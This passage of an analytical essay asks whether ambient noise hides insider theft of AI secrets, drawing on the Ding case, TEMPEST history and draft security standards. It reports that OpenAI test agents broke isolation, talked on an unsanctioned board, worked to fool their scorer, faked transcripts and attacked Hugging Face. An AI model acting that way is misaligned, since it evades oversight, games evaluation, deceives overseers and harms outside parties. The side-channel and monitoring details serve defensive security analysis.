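Google's door records for three days in December 2023 wrongly showed Ding at his office in the United States while he was in China, because a colleague had scanned his badge for him. Investigators discovered this from video of the entrance, but only on December 29, after they had other reasons to suspect him. An independent record can expose a false one, as BC Hydro's electricity meters did, but only if someone compares the two.

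Working out the extent of the theft also took time. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Indictment* (2024) cites more than 500 confidential files, and the version filed eleven months later cites more than 1,000. The increase may reflect broader charges as well as new discoveries. At trial, the government identified 105 of the documents as trade secrets, according to Bloomberg Government's *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm*.

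### How the case ended

In January 2026, after an 11-day trial, a jury convicted Ding on seven counts of trade-secret theft and seven of economic espionage, which requires an intent to benefit a foreign government. On August 20, Judge Vince Chhabria threw out the espionage convictions but let the theft convictions stand. According to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026), the judge found too little evidence that Ding knew or intended that China's government would benefit.

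Chhabria sentenced Ding on September 1 to one day less than a year in prison, followed by two years of supervised release. Ding must also pay nearly $190,000 in restitution, according to *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* (Miller, 2026). He is appealing, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

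The ruling of August 20 described the theft as "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*. If that is right, an insider did not need great skill to go unnoticed for a year and a half at a company with extensive logs. This is worrying for document theft, but it is much weaker evidence about the theft of model weights, which are hundreds of times larger and which far fewer employees need to handle.

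In an older case that also involved Google, Anthony Levandowski, who later became an executive at Uber, pleaded guilty to stealing a trade secret from Google's self-driving car program. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Uber Executive Sentenced To 18 Months In Jail* reports that he admitted one of 33 counts and had to pay about $756,000 in restitution. Because of the plea, the criminal case never went to trial, and no witness testified in it about what Google's monitoring had caught or missed. The case confirms that trusted staff steal this kind of technology, but it adds little evidence about ambient noise as a defense.

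### The agents at OpenAI

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well tens of thousands of AI agents could exploit security flaws in software. It meant to keep the agents isolated from one another. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned message board. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, investigated with a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organization.

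Because of a mistake in the test, many of these agents had impossible tasks, and they worked together on ways to fool the program that scored them. On July 11, this led to an attack by about 700 agents on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR found that some recognized that the attack was outside their assigned task but joined anyway. The agents' main aim seems to have been to learn how the scoring worked. They were not trying to steal model weights, so the incident is evidence about detecting AI insiders in general rather than about weight theft.

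The agents sent more than 500 messages and files an hour on average, based on METR's count from the board's first message on the evening of July 8 to the end of July 13. The messages were stored in readable form, and OpenAI later gave METR a copy. Someone looking in the right place would not have needed long averaging to detect a signal this strong.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), citing OpenAI's technical report, reports that a security monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to suspicious activity on June 27. This was eleven days before the message board started and two weeks before the attack. According to Axios, OpenAI missed or failed to act on several signs that its models were exploiting security flaws and breaking out of their test environments.

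OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* describes how the company detected and investigated the unexpected behavior. One of its lessons is that the controls for preventing, detecting and limiting attacks must be robust and independent of one another, so that a failure in one, such as the agents' isolation, need not disable the others.

OpenAI did not immediately connect the activity it was investigating with the attack on Hugging Face. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, compiled a chronology from OpenAI's talk at a security conference. After its internal investigation, OpenAI asked Hugging Face to cancel some access credentials. Hugging Face had already cancelled them, which is how OpenAI learned that its own agents were responsible for the attack.

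Hugging Face also changed its own procedures, and writes in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that a serious alert now reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week. July 11 was a Saturday, so the wording may mean that weekend alerts used to wait longer, but this is a guess.

It is also unclear whether anyone's monitoring stopped the attack. Activity fell sharply on July 12, when many of the agents' runs ended, and METR does not know why so many ended at once.

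### When the records are the noise

METR's investigation is the best evidence in either case that the volume of data alone makes misconduct hard to find. Its investigators knew what had happened and roughly when, and they had the messages and about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and reasoning. But the transcripts were so long that they had to delegate much of the reading to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. After the investigators pointed out gaps in the data in their second report, OpenAI invited them back and gave them a more complete set, which still lacked a small fraction of the relevant activity.

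Security staff watching the tests as they ran would have had a harder job, with tens of thousands of agents to follow and no message board to look for. The other agents' ordinary work may have given cover, but METR did not test this. Its remit covered the agents' behavior, not OpenAI's process for detecting and investigating the incident.

The agents also tried to falsify their own transcripts because they wrongly expected the scoring program to read them. METR found small-scale falsification in about 7 percent of the transcripts it evaluated, or roughly 90. Like Ding's badge scans, the false entries hid behavior by changing the record, which works in both quiet and noisy systems.

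Google and OpenAI both had relevant records well before they understood what those records meant, so collecting telemetry does not ensure that anyone examines it in time to act. This conclusion is limited because hindsight makes the important entries look more obvious than they were. OpenAI knew exactly what its agents were supposed to be doing, an advantage that the single operator of a dedicated cluster should also have over a cloud provider, but it still did not respond promptly.

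The delays also had different causes. Google's monitoring apparently missed the early uploads, and a better detector might have helped. OpenAI's monitoring tool raised an alert in June, and a more sensitive tool would have helped little if nobody followed up on its alerts.

### Thefts that never become cases

The larger problem with this evidence is selection bias. An incident becomes public only if somebody discovers and discloses it, so a theft that ambient noise hid completely would not appear in any indictment or incident report. We would therefore expect to know of no case in which noise gave decisive cover, whether such cases are common or nonexistent.

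Because the public record includes only discovered thefts, it can reverse the apparent effect of noise. Suppose that a hundred insiders steal from quiet systems and a hundred from noisy ones, and that defenders discover half of the first group and a tenth of the second. The public record would then contain fifty thefts from quiet systems and ten from noisy ones, so noisy systems would look safer. These numbers are hypothetical, and the real ones are unknown because nobody can count undiscovered thefts.

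Masking leaves just as little evidence. An eavesdropper who gives up because of interference from other machines has no reason to report it, and the intended victim never finds out. Incident records therefore omit the cases where noise most clearly succeeded, whether it helped the defender or the thief.

Decisions about disclosure and prosecution further limit which cases become public. A company that discovers a theft may prefer to handle it privately, and prosecutors choose cases they expect to win. The attack on Hugging Face had an outside victim, which made it harder to keep quiet than a similar episode inside one company. METR's access depended on OpenAI's cooperation, and OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report. METR stands by its conclusions and says the redactions removed nothing important to those conclusions, except where the report notes otherwise. But it also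 acknowledges that concern about discouraging other companies from inviting investigators influenced some of its decisions about the text.

METR wants independent investigations of serious incidents involving AI agents to establish, among other things, which safeguards were active at the time, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*. A full investigation could take weeks or months. The resulting reports would make it easier to tell whether a monitor missed a signal or had never been switched on.

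To measure the effect of noise, an investigator would need to know how much similar but harmless activity surrounded the misconduct, how many false alarms the staff were handling, and how quickly they noticed comparable events in quieter conditions. No public account of an insider theft or agent incident appears to include all of these figures. Companies could collect them without waiting for a theft by staging harmless test transfers at busy and quiet times and counting how many their security staff notice.

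## What security standards put in the place of ambient noise

The US military has worried about leaked emissions since the 1940s. The main public account of how this began is *TEMPEST*, a formerly secret article from an in-house journal of the National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals intelligence agency. TEMPEST was the agency's cover name for the problem. Schneier (2009), in *The Discovery of TEMPEST*, names Jeffrey Friedman as the author and dates the article to 1972. NSA released parts of it in 2007, according to Crypto Museum, a website on the history of cipher machines.

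During the Second World War, the US Army and Navy enciphered teletype messages with a mixing device from Bell Telephone. While one was running in a Bell laboratory, a researcher noticed that an oscilloscope in a distant part of the room spiked each time the machine advanced. He could read the original message from the spikes. The Army's Signal Corps doubted that this would work outside a laboratory, so Bell's engineers set up in a building on Varick Street in New York, about 80 feet from a working Army cipher center, and recorded for about an hour. Three or four hours later, they had recovered about 75 percent of the text, despite what was presumably plenty of electrical clutter in wartime Manhattan.

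Bell suggested three remedies: shielding the machine with metal to block emissions, filtering out signals that travel along power and telephone lines, and masking. It built a shielded, filtered version of the mixer, but the Signal Corps rejected it because the enclosed machine had trouble shedding heat and was hard to maintain and operate. According to Cipher Machines and Cryptology, another history website, the Radio Advisory Committee would not accept masking with added interference signals.

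The Signal Corps settled for distance, telling commanders to control a zone about 100 feet in diameter around each communications center. With the center in the middle, the zone extends only about 50 feet in each direction, less than the distance from which Bell's engineers had just read the Army's messages.

### The ten-teletype rule

After the war, the problem was largely forgotten until the CIA rediscovered it in 1951, in the same type of mixer. The policy that followed required signals intelligence sites to control a zone of 200 feet in all directions, run at least ten teletypes at once, or get a waiver. NSA calls the 200-foot figure "quite arbitrary". It was the largest zone that most sites could reasonably maintain, and interception from farther away would have been very difficult with the equipment of the time.

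The second choice is the clearest public example of an official rule that counted surrounding activity as protection. The masking was ambient noise at a site that already had ten busy teletypes, but engineered noise at a quieter site that had to run extra machines on purpose.

Ten teletypes running together gave fairly weak protection, judged by channel capacity. If all ten are equally strong and equally far from the eavesdropper, the combined signal from the other nine is nine times as powerful as the target's, so the signal-to-noise ratio is about −9.5 dB. MIRI's less strict example required −22 dB, which would take about 144 other teletypes. Teletype signals also have a regular structure, so they are probably easier to separate than random noise. But the policy was meant only to make interception and analysis difficult, not to meet a calculated limit.

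Some of NSA's other early findings resemble problems with AI hardware. By 1955, engineers had modified teletypes so that all the relays for a character operated at once, producing one spike instead of five. The size of the spike still depended on the character, and analysts could read it quickly. Simultaneous activity gave little protection when all of it was related to the secret, as with the parallel threads on a GPU.

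The agency also studied microphones hidden in cipher rooms. It found that ordinary soundproofing tiles, installed to improve security, made the machines easier to overhear because the tiles absorbed echoes that had accidentally protected the machines by blurring recordings.

Besides weakening the signal, a controlled zone gives guards a defined area to search. In 1962, an officer inspecting the 200-foot zone around a small US cipher center in Japan found a concealed antenna at a hospital about 100 feet away. The antenna was gone by the next day.

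In later US test rules, ambient noise is mainly something for the tester to record. Cryptome (1999), an online document archive, published a transcription of the rules known as TEMPEST/1-92, which the SL5 draft cites. Testers look for emissions that vary with the data inside the equipment. If they find none, they must still measure the background emissions of the equipment and the test room, probably because a noisy background could hide a leak from the tester and the equipment might later run somewhere quieter.

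### RAND's five levels

RAND (2024) brought these concerns to AI companies in *Securing AI Model Weights*, which introduced the five security levels that the SL5 draft builds on. A system at SL1 can probably stop amateurs, and one at SL2 can stop most opportunistic professionals. SL3 is meant to stop criminal syndicates and insiders, SL4 most ordinary operations by the leading state hackers, and SL5 most top-priority operations by the most capable states. RAND based the levels largely on interviews with 32 experts.

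Protection against emissions first appears at SL4, where the system that stores the weights must withstand "the simplest of TEMPEST attacks". SL5 adds advanced measures against side channels, such as noise injection and time delays. None of the measures in RAND's overview relies on ambient noise at any level.

A company at SL3 is therefore supposed to be safe from insiders without any specific protection against emissions. But it must regularly search its premises for unauthorized devices, and these searches could uncover a sensor an insider had planted.

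Emissions probably come this late in the list because the weights are large. RAND reports that many people consider it infeasible to leak a full set of weights through a side channel. The greater concern is that a side channel could leak a key that decrypts the weights or gives access to them. RAND's experts disagreed more about side channels than about most conventional hacking methods. They also disagreed about the top two levels in general. Some thought the SL3 measures would be enough against any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the most capable states. RAND recommends noise injection only at SL5, where its experts agreed least.

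RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) adapts the five levels to the know-how behind AI models and lists 44 ways to steal it, compared with 38 for weights. Some insights are small enough to pass on in a short conversation or pick up from a visible screen, and neither kind of noise does much to prevent that.

### Shielded rooms and two-person access

The SL5 draft by Thiergart and colleagues is more specific than RAND, but it is only version 0.1, from March 2026. It covers measures that companies must plan years in advance, such as buildings and custom hardware. The aim is for AI companies to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, within six months of deciding to. The draft assumes an attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 experts, several years and up to $1 billion.

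All equipment that can reach the protected information belongs in a Red Zone, a hardened area based on US rules for rooms that hold intelligence secrets. The walls, floor and ceiling form a continuous barrier. Radio shielding keeps emissions in, and dedicated power conditioning prevents anyone from analyzing the power line to learn about the activity inside. Wireless devices are forbidden.

Systems that handle the most valuable models also need shielded racks inside the shielded room. The racks must weaken emissions by 100 dB, or a factor of ten billion in power, over a wide range of frequencies. A defender relying on noise alone would have to make it ten billion times as powerful to get the same signal-to-noise ratio, which helps explain why the draft relies on shielding. Thiergart and colleagues give two reasons for the racks. A foreign state could extract information from the emissions,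 and an advanced AI model might be able to vary them deliberately to send messages.

The models' weights stay in Weight Enclaves, isolated networks that each occupy a single facility. Only tested and cryptographically signed code can run there, and staff cannot program interactively. Research experiments that an AI model designs and runs take place in confined environments outside the enclave. An untrusted program should therefore never share a machine with the weights, so it matters less whether noise from other programs would mask a leak. Hardware also limits how much data can leave the enclave.

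Only people with the highest of five internal clearances may enter a Red Zone without an escort, and two authorized people must be present at all times. These rules guard against an insider standing at the next rack, whom ambient noise would hardly hinder. At least one person with the highest clearance must also help approve sensitive operations on the weights.

The draft counts misaligned AI models as insiders but does not yet include measures specific to them. Thiergart and colleagues expect most defenses against foreign states to help against such models too. That seems reasonable for shielding, isolation and limits on outgoing data, which work regardless of who is sending. It is less convincing for clearances and escorts, since the model has legitimate access to the machines without entering the building.

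Thiergart and colleagues leave several questions about emissions open, including whether racks need the full 100 dB and how to isolate power and cooling systems that several Red Zones share.

### NIST's draft and shared sites

Guo and Tomlinson's analysis for NIST is also a draft. NIST published it on July 27, 2026, and invited comments until September 25, so the text may change. It is meant as groundwork for later guidelines. Guo and Tomlinson write that no established standards currently exist specifically for AI data center security.

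The draft assumes that an AI data center serves many tenants, whereas Thiergart and colleagues do not. It lists side-channel attacks among the dangers of sharing hardware, along with "noisy neighbors", tenants whose heavy use slows everyone else down. The draft therefore treats the activity that disrupted older eavesdropping methods on Google's servers only as a threat to performance. This makes sense for an operator, because a neighbor busy enough to mask a leak may also make customers complain.

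Their suggested remedies include closer monitoring of how tenants use the system, repeated checks of every user and device, and confidential computing, which protects data in a sealed part of the hardware while programs use it. But confidential computing does not necessarily close side channels, as Lou and colleagues showed with performance counters.

Guo and Tomlinson also warn about the management processors that let administrators control servers remotely. Researchers have found serious weaknesses in these processors, which collect readings of temperature, power draw and fan speed. An intruder who took one over would get the same low-noise readings as the operator.

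The NIST draft covers only the computing environment. It leaves the building, site perimeter, power, cooling and staff to a separate effort, so it does not specify shielded rooms or racks. The SL5 draft specifies them, but for a network without outside customers or connections, which is closer to the single-tenant facilities that the Foundation for American Innovation studied. So neither draft has emissions rules written for a shared AI data center.

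### Noise that the defender can subtract

MIRI's May 2026 analysis gives engineered noise a much larger role. Under a possible international agreement on AI, inspectors would monitor a data center owned by a country or company they do not trust and record all traffic on the official cables. The owner might try to get around this with hidden radio, sound or power-line signals, and MIRI asks whether inspectors could make those channels too slow to be useful.

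Security measures would not have to block the channels completely. MIRI accepts a leak of a few kilobits per second, because at 5 kilobits per second a 70-billion-parameter model would take more than three years to leak. That limit is sensible for model weights but not for cryptographic keys, which are small enough to leak quickly at the same rate.

The design combines four kinds of defense. Inspectors search for hidden transmitters, enclosures and filters weaken any signal, jammers add noise, and sensors monitor for signals that should not be there. The jammers might seem to interfere with the sensors, since noise that masks a signal from its receiver could also hide it from the inspectors.

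MIRI describes two ways around this. In the first, the jammer pauses while the sensor listens, but too briefly for the sender to react. In the second, the jammer runs continuously, and the sensor receives a copy of the noise, or the secret starting values used to generate it, so that it can subtract the noise from its readings. MIRI reports that engineers have used ordinary radios to suppress the noise this way by 39 dB, which leaves about one eight-thousandth of its power.

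The hidden receiver gets all the noise while the inspectors' sensor gets almost none, so engineered noise can provide masking with very little cover. Ambient noise cannot do this as well, because the defender has no exact copy of it. Noise from neighboring machines stays in the sensor's readings, except for what the defender can predict.

Shielding helps the sensors as well. It keeps outside radio clutter out of the enclosure, so an unexpected signal inside is easier to notice.

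The analysis rests on only a three-week survey of published research, and MIRI recommends that the parties to an agreement build a prototype and have experts try to defeat it. It also assumes a "covert adversary", who cheats only when the risk of detection is low and who loses if inspectors catch a single attempt. That might describe a country that has signed an agreement, but it might not describe someone stealing a model, because a thief who gets the weights out has succeeded even if the company finds out an hour later. For an ordinary company, the limit on the speed of a leak is therefore more useful than the threat of detection.

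### Engineered and ambient noise compared

A defender who generates noise knows how strong it is at the source and can calculate roughly how much information could get through, whereas the noise level in a shared cloud can change with the provider's scheduling. The defender's calculation still depends on where the eavesdropper is. A sensor beside the leaking machine and far from the jammer will receive more signal and less noise than the defender planned for.

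Ambient noise such as the hum of air conditioning or the rhythm of a training run is often predictable enough for an attacker to remove. A good random generator produces no pattern to learn, although an attacker can still reduce its noise by averaging. MIRI's second method also makes the jammer's starting values a new secret to protect, because anyone who obtains them can subtract the noise too. Those values may be as small as an encryption key and leak as easily.

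Engineered noise can also last longer than ambient noise, which fades when neighbors finish their work or move to another server. A dedicated cluster has few neighbors to begin with. A noise generator can run day and night, but like power smoothing, it works only if someone maintains it and leaves it on.

The advantage is clearest in testing, because an engineer can measure a leak with the noise generator off, then turn it on and measure again. The operator of a shared cloud can't ask its customers to stop work for a test, and even if it could, the result would apply only to the mix of customers it had that day. The SL5 draft of Thiergart and colleagues includes a control from NIST's general security catalog that requires organizations to prevent exfiltration and to test for it regularly. An operator could repeat such tests after every change to the building or the hardware.

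### The case against replacing it

Ambient noise is free, takes no time to install and cannot be installed badly. None of this is true of its replacements.

MIRI estimates that parts for its defenses would cost between $35,000 and $150,000 for a group of eight racks, or about 0.1 to 0.5 percent of the price of the racks. The range is wide because manufacturers currently make suitable power filters mostly by hand, so their cost in large numbers is hard to predict. Guards and inspections cost extra. A thorough inspection means taking racks apart, and MIRI estimates that inspecting ten racks would put tens of millions of dollars of hardware at risk.

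Ten racks may also be too few. If someone has tampered with a share p of the racks and inspectors take apart n of them at random, the chance of finding at least one is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

Ten inspections have a 65 percent chance of finding hidden hardware if a tenth of the racks contain it, but only about a 10 percent chance if one in a hundred does. These figures assume that inspectors always recognize hidden hardware when they see it, and MIRI is unsure whether they would.

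These measures also slow down the work they protect. RAND's list includes time delays, and its SL5 measures also include constant inference time, which makes a model's quick answers take as long as its slow ones. The SL5 draft slows down whole projects, because chip makers have to build some of the security features into their designs before production starts, so companies have to ask for them years ahead.

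Shielding has to be nearly complete to work. A room full of AI hardware needs large openings for air, water, power and data cables, and each opening can leak. MIRI considers the 100 dB specification complex to meet under these conditions, so its design uses cheaper enclosures and adds jamming. The Signal Corps faced the same conflict between shielding and cooling when it rejected Bell's mixer, and a modern AI rack produces far more heat than a teletype.

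A company may also find it hard to tell whether the work was done properly. A poorly sealed door or a broken filter doesn't interrupt the computing, so nobody will notice it without measuring. Under the SL5 draft, the company's own security officer certifies the facility, and Thiergart and colleagues ask whether this gives meaningful assurance compared with government approval. One expert told RAND that even classified government networks with no intended connection to the internet had about 300 unintended communication events a year.
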